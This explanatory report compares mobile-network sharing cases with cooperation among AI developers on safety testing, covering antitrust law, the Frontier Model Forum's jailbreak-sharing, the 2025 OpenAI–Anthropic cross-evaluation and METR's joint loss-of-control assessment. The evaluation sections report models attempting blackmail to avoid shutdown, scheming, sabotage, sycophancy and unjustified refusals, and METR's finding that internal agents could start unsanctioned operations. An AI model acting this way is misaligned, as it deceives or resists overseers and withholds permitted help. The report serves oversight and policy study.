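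The European Commission's *Case AT.40305* (2022) explains why the arrangement may have discouraged upgrades. T-Mobile used the 2100 MHz band to add capacity to its 4G network, but CETIN's equipment could not support this. In 2017 T-Mobile had 4G in that band on roughly a thousand masts in the west and none in the east. Vodafone-funded road tests in April 2018 showed that T-Mobile's eastern customers got slower speeds for the same price.

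Upgrade charges were another obstacle. A guest that wanted more capacity paid the full cost of the new equipment plus part of its host's overheads. For example, an upgrade that costs 10 and would earn the guest 11 is worth making on the guest's own network, but not if a host charges 12 for it.

The operators could also learn too much about each other. Their contracts allowed them to exchange traffic forecasts and did not fully prohibit sharing investment plans or revenues per customer. Senior managers and non-technical staff could see some of this information. An operator that knows its rival has no plans to upgrade can safely delay its own upgrade. Separating CETIN from O2 did not solve the problem, because CETIN's contract required it to give O2 information that would reveal T-Mobile's investment plans.

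The European Commission thought that both operators could have built 4G networks alone. Their licences required each to build one nationwide, and Vodafone had done so. The Commission also identified less restrictive options, such as sharing only masts, sharing radio equipment in a smaller area, or leaving each operator freer to upgrade.

These findings were preliminary, and the case ended in a settlement in July 2022, when the European Commission made the companies' commitments legally binding. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's competition chief, was quoted by Consulting Point as saying that the commitments removed technical and financial disincentives to independent upgrades and limited the exchange of information. The operators could continue to share their networks. The process took seven years from Vodafone's complaint, and AI developers would replace their models many times in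 that period.

New Zealand has allowed sharing that is just as deep. Its three national operators, Spark, One NZ and 2degrees, jointly own the Rural Connectivity Group, which builds masts with public support in places that had poor coverage or none. All three use the same radio equipment on these masts. But unlike the Telstra deal, which left out Optus, the group includes every national operator, and it works mainly where there was little competition to lose. Poor service on the shared masts is harder to notice because there is no rival national network to compare it with. That drawback is acceptable where nobody would have built alone, but it would be hard to justify in a city.

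### Applying the same tests to AI developers

Mobile operators can share networks in the countryside and compete in the cities. AI developers sell the same models everywhere, so they would have to separate sharing from competition by activity rather than by region. They could pool test sets, data on human performance or secure rooms, and still train, price and release their models independently. No developer would give up a product the way TPG gave up its regional network.

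However, developers also compete on safety. A bank or hospital may prefer a more thoroughly tested model. If the members of a shared facility agreed to run only the common tests, none could win customers by testing more. The Czech case suggests that, to avoid this, each member should be free to run and publish extra tests, and the facility should charge no more for them than they cost.

Pooling could also weaken developers' incentive to invest in testing. A team shared by four developers might miss the same fault in all four models, whereas separate teams might find different faults. The case for sharing is therefore strongest for work that each developer would otherwise skip or do badly, and weakest for routine tests that each can easily afford.

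The effect on outsiders matters too, as the Telstra case shows. Suppose that measuring human performance on a set of tasks costs $9 million and the three largest developers split the cost. Each pays $3 million, while a smaller rival pays $9 million for the same data. That disadvantage might be tolerable on its own, but it would be much more serious if governments or large customers began to insist on results from the shared facility and the rival could not use it. A facility set up by smaller developers to match the leader's testing would be closer to the Optus deal.

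A test set reveals little about its users' plans, but a booking to test an unreleased model may reveal that a launch is near. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that a competitor with access to such a model might infer commercially sensitive information from it. A separate company, like the one the UK operators set up, can protect such secrets only if it does not have to pass one rival's plans to another, as CETIN's example shows.

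### When a shared test becomes an agreement not to release

Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examined how US competition (antitrust) law would treat cooperation on AI safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", normally condemning them without weighing the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

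Joint testing and shared test sets would probably come under the rule of reason. An agreement to delay or limit releases is much riskier, because a court might see it as a restriction of output. Felstead examines Alaga and Schuett's proposal for coordinated pauses, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers are told, and they also stop work on similar models until adequate safeguards are in place. The legal risk depends on what commits the developers to stopping.

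| What leads developers to pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because they have made no agreement |
| They sign a contract with one another | Considerable, and a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Each signs with the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails | Still a possible restriction of output, but an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
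| A law or regulation requires it | None, if they pause to comply with it |

The same test could therefore be safe or risky under competition law, depending on what happens after a model fails. If a facility reports the result and leaves the decision to the developer, it is only providing a test. If the members have promised one another not to release any model that fails, they have also agreed to limit what they sell. The first arrangement may not improve safety, because the developer can still release a model that fails.

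Market allocation is easier to avoid. Felstead gives the example of two leading developers agreeing that one will serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work. Even an unspoken division of this kind might attract suspicion. Dividing up the testing work should be less of a problem, because one developer could write cybersecurity tests and another biology tests without either giving up any customers.

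Information exchange is harder to limit. If two developers each learn that the other will not release a model before June, both can wait without agreeing to. People worried about AI safety might welcome the delay because it gives both companies more time for testing, but competition authorities would see two rivals that had stopped pushing each other to improve. Felstead lists planned release dates and pricing plans among the information that could weaken competition.

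### US guidance and proposed protections

In 2000, the federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors that American companies could consult for more than two decades. The guidelines included "safety zones" for arrangements that the agencies presumed lawful. One covered partners with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it.

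The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that they relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, was still calling for their reinstatement in March 2026 and mentioned no replacement. Companies were left to rely on the Sherman Act, court decisions and a few more specific laws. The loss may matter less for AI than it seems; Felstead doubts that the old safety zones would have helped the leading developers. There are so few of these developers that a facility most of them joined would probably have exceeded the zones' limits.

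The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 fits shared testing fairly well. It guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures. Partners that notify the agencies can also limit damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. The act covers experiments, testing and running the facilities for them. It does not cover exchanges of price or cost information that the project does not need, agreements to divide markets, or restrictions on what the partners sell. The guarantee applies to work under a contract, so developers that cooperate informally might not qualify.

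Felstead wants Congress to extend this act to safety pauses. A qualifying pause would have to respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered ability, and be transparent, time-limited and open to review. Without such conditions, developers could use safety as an excuse to slow down together while their existing products kept earning money.

Felstead also supports an exemption modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a version for AI, which would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from the most advanced models. The exemption would give developers more certainty than the rule of reason, but it would also be easier to abuse. For example, a company could tell a rival its release date and claim it did so for safety reasons. To address this, the institute's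 draft would let the federal agencies ask a court to stop anti-competitive conduct even where the exemption applies.

New guidelines would be quicker to produce than legislation. Felstead suggests they either list safety research as a protected activity or state that it will be judged under the rule of reason. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission by March 2026, had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. But guidelines would not stop private companies from suing, and a later administration could change them.

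### Whether the legal risk is overstated

Felstead concedes that most of the cooperation AI developers have in mind would probably be lawful. Joint red teaming and reports of safety incidents are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and courts would probably uphold most joint safety work if challenged. Investigations are also expensive, so agencies do not open one just because competitors work together.

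Felstead replies that legal uncertainty can deter companies even when they would win in court. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law permits. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly available models, and Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been the reason. The limited scope of that exercise is weak evidence that antitrust law held it back, because a developer has good commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model from its closest rival even if the law allows sharing it.

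Developers can also describe a planned project to the Department of Justice and ask for a "business review". The department may reply that it does not intend to challenge the project, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Felstead wrote in 2025 that no leading AI developer had yet asked for a review, perhaps because a refusal to state intentions would leave developers more uncertain than before. Even a favourable letter would not bind the department permanently. But a request limited to a common test set, with no exchange of release plans and no promise to delay a model, would have a good chance of a favourable answer.

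## Sharing directly between AI developers: a common fund and an exchange of models

AI developers have cooperated on some safety work despite legal uncertainty. Since 2023 some of the largest have paid into a common research fund and exchanged warnings through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. No outside evaluator was in charge of either arrangement.

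### Who belongs to the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum still had these six members in June 2026, according to testimony by its executive director (Meserole, 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) says a new member must show that it can develop or deploy the most advanced models at scale, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute. A small developer would struggle to meet the first condition. All six members are American companies.

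Each member has one seat on the board, much as each UK operator held an equal share of the joint company. Four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. That is enough to fund a small staff, working groups and published guidance, but hardly a testing laboratory.

In guidance from March 2025, the Forum proposed sorting the results of biological tests into three tiers: those developers should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep to themselves.

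### The AI Safety Fund

The four founders announced the AI Safety Fund, worth more than $10 million, in October 2023. Their joint statement, published as OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), also names four philanthropic donors: Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Packard Foundation. The Packard Foundation had not yet formally committed its money.

The announcement gives a total but not each donor's contribution, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company gave less than its share. The annual report puts the fund at $12 million. Even if the four companies had paid for all of it in equal parts, each would have given $3 million, a small sum for companies of this size. The money did go into a common fund, whereas the operators in the Shared Rural Network spent their £532 million separately on their own networks.

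The donors hired the Meridian Institute to run the fund instead of choosing the grants themselves. The institute took advice from a committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience of making grants, so the companies had some say in which projects were funded.

The fund was meant mainly to pay for new evaluations and red-teaming methods. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. One project it funded is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the research group SecureBio. Its 322 questions, many with original photographs or microscope images, measure how well a model can help someone whose virus experiment has gone wrong. Company safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test whether or not their employer paid for it. This allows free riding, but it also lets a small developer run the same test as OpenAI.

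Another grant went to Nemesys Insights for a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, Nemesys had completed the work by June 2025. But as of the annual report that December, the data were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would help an attacker. Some test sets are too dangerous to share with everyone, so someone has to decide who may have them.

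In its second round, the fund asked for proposals in late 2024, received more than 100, and awarded over $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists some work that suits shared funding well, such as a Morgan State University study measuring how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI tools. But models change a great deal in a year, so a fund that takes that long to choose projects may end up paying for tests that the best models already pass.

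In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum, which now manages the grants, answers to a board of the companies whose models the grantees test. The second round of grants still went to outside groups, including the evaluators Apollo Research and FAR.AI, and several of the funded projects look for weaknesses in the kinds of models the members sell. Even so, the public had more reason to trust the choice of projects when an independent administrator ran the fund.

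According to the annual report, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund has allocated more than $10 million. That leaves less than $2 million, which the Forum plans to spend on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research. The latest news on the *AI Safety Fund* page is the December 2025 announcement of the second round. A fund that spends a single pool of donations can create a test set, but someone else will have to pay for new questions when the old ones become too easy for models. The UK's grant agreement, by contrast, covers the costs of running the masts for 20 years.

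### What the members tell one another

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections. Sharing is voluntary, only members take part, and the agreement covers three kinds of information:

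- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model;
- abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The Forum had already passed on some warnings informally. For instance, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum made sure researchers at the other companies knew about them.

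By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The update does not give the number of warnings or name the companies that supplied them, and Felstead had said a few months earlier that few details of the system were public. Outsiders would therefore be unable to tell if a member collected everyone else's warnings and held back its own.

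Members have also used the Forum to protect their products. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information about "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor collects a model's answers, against the owner's rules, to help build its own model. Stopping this may improve safety somewhat, because a copy might lack the original's safeguards. Each member also has a strong reason to contribute because doing so protects its revenue, whereas a company that warns others about a new jailbreak gets no such direct reward.

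The Frontier Model Forum wants to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading developers. It is also working on common methods, and its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes one for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Without a common scale, two companies might rate the same jailbreak differently and spend their time on the wrong one. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar scores, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

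The members therefore share money, warnings, some test data and some methods. The Forum's arrangements do not give members access to one another's unreleased models, or provide common computers or secure premises for testing. Felstead considers a body like the Forum useful for agreeing on principles and sharing some information, but expects deeper cooperation and binding commitments to come from direct dealings between companies. The members are like mobile operators that jointly fund research into better masts and warn one another about storms, but still build separate networks.

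### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. The tests covered only models already on sale: Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI. The Claude models, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which can work through a problem in writing before they answer.

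OpenAI (2025) tested the Claude models through their public API, which lets customers' software send prompts to a model. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside its models, such as filters, because they would have interfered with the tests. The models kept their training to refuse harmful requests. Access was black-box, so neither company had to hand over its models' weights.

OpenAI tested whether the Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, or secretly acted against their instructions (scheming). Anthropic focused on harmful behaviour in long simulated conversations. In one part of its testing, an AI investigator ran 50 investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long, according to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

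| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users try to extract a secret password | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Factual questions, with no web search | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more things up |
| OpenAI | 13 scenarios that tempt a model to scheme, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse |
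| Anthropic | Simulated users ask for help with drugs, bioweapons or terrorism | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing to help than o3 or the Claude models |
| Anthropic | Extreme scenarios in which a refusal may be unjustified | o3 refused wrongly in about 4%, the highest rate; Sonnet 4 did so in under 1% |
| Anthropic | Simulated opportunities for subtle sabotage | Claude models succeeded more often, mainly because they were better at long tasks in general |

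Neither company found a model that was severely misaligned. But Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its own, sometimes attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down when the scenario gave it a strong reason and a clear opportunity. The models also sometimes agreed with simulated users who had delusions.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested different kinds of refusal and got different results. Claude models refused most in OpenAI's tests, which asked for obscure facts that a model might not know. Anthropic counted refusals that had no good reason, and o3 had the most. Both results can be right, but a customer who read only one of the reports could get the wrong idea of which company's models are more cautious.

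Each company reported some results that favoured the other's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned overall than its own Opus 4. This is encouraging evidence that rivals can test each other fairly, although each company knew the other was about to publish a report on its models.

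### Why a rival's tests are hard to read

In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the automated scores alone would have made Claude look less safe than it was. The test used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 versions, and software graded the answers. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the answers and concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap. In one misgraded case, a simulated landlord asked how to turn away tenants with babies or disabilities without admitting it. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria and said that they must apply equally to everyone, and the software marked this as a failure.

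Both companies also used tests that they had developed on their own models. OpenAI's testers had found many of their trick conversations by attacking particular OpenAI models, and they replayed the same conversations to Claude. This may have made Claude's results look better than they should, because Claude could have different weak points. Anthropic's tools did not suit OpenAI's API well, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results.

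Anthropic left o3-pro out of its tests because the model was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports", according to its report, as quoted by VentureBeat. OpenAI left out the results of tests that used "developer messages", an extra layer of instructions that its own models accept and Claude does not. In one test, where a maths tutor must not give away the answer, these messages raised GPT-4.1's score to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98. Leaving out these results makes the comparison more equal, but it shows OpenAI's models as less reliable than they might be in a product that uses the messages.

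The companies did not estimate how often the bad behaviour would happen in real use. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, and Anthropic warned in a later post that such simulations never perfectly match real use. The results also dated quickly, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, after the tests but before the reports came out.

The exchange still gave each company something it would have struggled to produce alone. Anthropic tried scenarios that OpenAI did not normally test, including some in which a model might report its employer's crimes. Anthropic also argued that no single team could think of every useful test, which supports the worry that one shared testing team might miss faults that separate teams would catch. OpenAI's tests showed that some models from both companies answered harmful requests if the user asked how people had done such things in the past. A developer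 that discovers such a trick can help its rivals by telling them about it, which is the purpose of the Forum's agreement.

OpenAI reported that the tests were fairly easy to run, but that standard testing tools would make another round easier. Sharing such tools could carry little risk for developers, since the tools reveal little about anyone's models.

### The dispute over Claude access

On 1 August 2025, between the tests and the reports, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Crouse (2025) explains in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in the period before GPT-5's release. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models to measure progress and improve safety was common practice.

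*Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (Techzine, 2025) suggests that Anthropic withdrew the special access it had granted OpenAI for the joint tests, and reports that both companies described the withdrawal as unrelated to the exchange. Crouse instead describes a dispute over OpenAI's wider use of Claude, and says Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. If Crouse is right, the dispute did not stop OpenAI from testing Claude's safety.

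OpenAI's use of Claude shows how hard it is to separate safety testing from product development. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes a Wired report that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared its answers with those of its own models, including on prompts about self-harm and defamation. OpenAI could then adjust its models in response. This kind of safety test also lets a company learn from a competitor. An agreement that allows the testing but forbids the learning has to specify who may run the tests and what they may do with the results. Otherwise the decision falls to the company that owns the model, which has an interest in the outcome.

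OpenAI also complained that its own API remained open to Anthropic. The joint tests had been based on reciprocity, but Anthropic's ordinary terms of service did not require it to give a rival the same access that the rival gave it.

The joint exercise was a pilot, so neither company was bound to repeat it. By April 2026 the two were cooperating again, this time with Google, to detect copying of their models. That required them to exchange information but not to give one another access to their models.

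### How a model exchange differs from hosting a rival's antennas

OpenAI and Anthropic avoided setting a price for access by making a swap, much as Vodafone, O2 and Three did when each agreed to build a third of their shared masts. Each AI developer supplied access to its models and the work of its testers, and received a report on its own models in return.

But a swap only works between companies that have about the same amount to offer. EE had more rural masts than its rivals, so it had less to gain from a simple trade. A developer with a large testing team would be in EE's position with a small developer whose tests it did not need. The small developer would then have to pay, offer something else or go without.

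The greatest difference is that a developer testing a partner's model necessarily learns how it behaves, while operators that share only a mast learn little about each other. OpenAI's report describes which subjects made the Claude models refuse most often, which arguments persuaded Sonnet 4 to break its instructions, and how Opus 4's written reasoning tended to hide deception better than o3's. All of this is useful for safety, but some of it would also help a competitor design or sell a better product.

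The companies gave up little by exchanging models in 2025, because any paying customer could have learned much of the same information. Early access to an unreleased model would reveal far more. But testing can do the most good before release, because the developer can still fix a fault before it harms anyone.

A rival also has mixed motives as a tester. It has reason to look hard for faults, since each one it publishes may win it customers. But two companies that test each other regularly might become lenient to protect their own models. The 2025 reports contain enough criticism to suggest that this did not happen the first time.

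Direct exchanges also take more work as more developers join. If each of *n* developers tests all the others, they run *n*(*n* − 1) tests. Two companies need two tests, but the Forum's six members would need 30, and every pair would have to agree on access, confidentiality and what to publish. A single tester that examined all six would need only six agreements.

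## One evaluator for four competitors: METR's 2026 risk report

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR evaluate them, although they compete with one another, and gave it access to internal models and confidential information. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. The arrangement required four agreements, one with each developer. If each developer had instead tested the other three, it would have taken 12 sets of tests.

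METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) split off from the Alignment Research Center in 2023. Until 2026 it mostly tested one model at a time, often shortly before release. In November 2025, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on the industry. The 2026 exercise was the pilot for this plan.

### From internal models to a public report

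The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the written reasoning that developers often hide from customers). A tester can see from this reasoning that a model planned to mislead someone, even when the final answer looks harmless.

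Access to prompts, answers and written reasoning is still black-box access, but METR also asked each company what its models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was progressing. METR could not have learned some of the answers from prompts. For example, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the companies said they had not intentionally trained their models to make the written reasoning look legible, though the only evidence for this was the companies' own word. This matters because reasoning that a company has polished for readers may no longer reflect how the model reached its answer.

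METR also used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. An evaluator can reuse tests like these for every company it examines. The companies' staff still had to do substantial work because nobody had run such a process before.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Next, each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The public report is over 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements. The companies received a draft a week before publication. METR made minor edits in response to their comments but did not need their approval.

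The report came out on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment ended. By then the companies may already have been using newer models. But the fixed dates helped the companies, because assessing all four in the same month reveals nothing about anyone's release plans, unlike a booking to test one unreleased model.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. It also concluded that the risk would grow in the coming months. METR told its donors that its deep access had let it state an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

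### What the companies could keep out

Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports to a company for approval. In the pilot, the companies gave up approval of the public report but kept control over which facts about them it could include. METR could publish a conclusion that a company disliked, but not always the evidence behind it.

METR also let any company leave silently at any point before that company approved the release of non-public information. A company could read its private report first and then decide whether to stay. This protected companies from the embarrassment of a public withdrawal and probably made them more willing to join an untested process. But because a silent exit leaves no public trace, readers cannot know whether any other company took part. If five companies had started and the one with the worst private report had left, the public report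 would have covered only the other four and made the industry look safer than it was. Nothing suggests that this happened.

The UK's mobile operators had no such way out, because their coverage obligations were in their licences.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective. The rule protected trade secrets, and METR didn't have to explain each redaction in a way that might reveal what was removed. But readers cannot tell how much is missing. METR says the undisclosed redactions included interesting details that supported its main claims. If so, the published evidence is somewhat weaker than the evidence METR saw, and readers have to trust METR that nothing important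 was lost.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why missing evidence matters even when the conclusion is sound. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own view. Otherwise they cannot tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one. Rival companies need the details too, because Cotra says they have found it very difficult to share safety evidence privately and learn about one another's work mainly from what is public. A redaction that protects one company's secret may therefore prevent three others from copying a good safety practice.

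METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. This protected whichever company would have come out worst and made a joint exercise less threatening for all of them. But a customer or regulator can learn little from the report about which company is the most careful. Avoiding comparisons also weakens the companies' incentive to maintain strong safeguards, since they get no public credit for them and a finding about the whole group can obscure one company's weak safeguards.

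Other organisations do publish comparisons. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies and ranks them by name. It placed Anthropic first, moved Meta up from sixth to fourth, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Such rankings put pressure on the companies at the bottom. But a company that expects a bad grade has little reason to give the graders access to its internal models, so an evaluator that needs confidential access may have to put less pressure on companies.

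More broadly, METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the pilot's design, including the silent exit, and made it slower to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. A reader commenting on METR's summary argued that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary exercise, since a company can refuse to take part again, and METR cannot assess the company's internal models without its consent.

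### Who pays METR

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write. Developers usually charge by the token, so free tokens are in effect computing credits. METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The companies therefore support METR in kind, though they pay none of its salaries.

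Donors provide nearly all of METR's money. Its first large grant came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative that backed a $38 million joint programme by METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). On 14 August 2026, in a notice listed on its *Updates* page, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly six times the size of the AI Safety Fund. The new money is for all of METR's work, including research on AI abilities and investigations of incidents, so the cost of a joint assessment can't be worked out from the total.

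METR names many of its donors:

- foundations, including the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation;
- individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, along with several other named people;
- pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which combine many people's donations;
- the UK government's AI Security Institute.

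METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. It lists its donors but not how much each gave, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR depends heavily on one or two of them.

METR also refuses donations that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct, according to its *Why donate?*. Without this rule, a company's staff could become major funders of its evaluator even if the company gave nothing.

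Rules about money do not remove personal ties between evaluators and the companies they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. That standard is a fair one to aim for, but it is hard to meet because few people understand the most advanced models well enough to assess them, and many of those people know one another. A shared evaluator can at least publish such ties, as METR did, so that readers can take them into account.

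METR also faces limits other than money. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes a statement that METR and similar groups are "woefully under-resourced" for the speed of AI development. METR was struggling to build new tests fast enough and to carry out all the assessments that companies and governments wanted. A joint exercise saves some effort because staff can develop their methods once, but they still have to study each company's models and answers separately.

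### Keeping four companies' secrets

METR sorts the company data it holds into four classes by sensitivity. The least sensitive is published material, followed by unpublished results from public models. The third class covers private models and hidden reasoning, including the digital keys that give access to them. The fourth covers how companies design and train their models, when they plan to release them, and what has gone wrong internally, much of which competitors would like to know.

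METR (2026) described in February how it keeps such information separate. Only the researchers evaluating a private model can see its output. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions. METR warns them that even admitting they lack access to a model can help others work out which models METR does have.

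These barriers work best when each team studies a single company. But writing a joint report probably requires at least some people to know what several companies have disclosed, which increases the risk that know-how will accidentally pass between rivals.

### Two attacks on METR in 2026

METR also has to protect the companies' secrets from outsiders. In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. It found no sign that attackers had reached sensitive information in either, but it treated both as near misses.

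The first began in March, when a researcher with no access to sensitive material ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. A software fault switched off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that lets software use a developer's models. The attacker then used the key for three weeks on models that were already public.

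The stolen use would have cost about $600,000 at commercial prices. METR lost no money because the developer had supplied the credits free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. But the free credits also made the theft harder to notice, because METR had no bill to check. METR also could not set a spending limit on that key, and its staff were accustomed to very heavy use during evaluations. It has since added spending alerts where it can.

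In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to the most advanced models. The attackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses in METR's public systems and tried to trick staff into giving up login details. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off staff access to sensitive data while it investigated.

Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a flaw in a public tool for viewing test transcripts. The flaw could have exposed unpublished results, and the tool's database contained some sensitive model data that should not have been there. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had briefly probed the same tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. METR later separated its public systems from its internal ones and hired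 a head of security.

A breach at a shared evaluator can expose several companies' secrets at once. Suppose four evaluators each hold one company's secrets, and each has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year. On average, 0.2 companies a year will lose their secrets. If one evaluator with the same 5% chance holds all four companies' secrets, the average is still 0.2, but any breach exposes all four. The chance is also unlikely to stay at 5%, because attackers have more to gain and will try harder. On the other hand, one evaluator can spend on a single secure system what four would have spread across separate ones. Sharing therefore makes the secrets safer only if the extra protection lowers the risk by more than the extra attacks raise it.

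### What METR did in the autumn

In its pilot report, METR said it tentatively planned a similar process for late 2026. It now lists a second risk assessment exercise, but this one covered only Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data. During this period, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

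In the pilot, METR had examined whether agents at four companies could escape control. The autumn assessment also had a narrower subject, which was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

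This time METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. Readers know much more about what is missing than they did in the pilot, but they still cannot check it.

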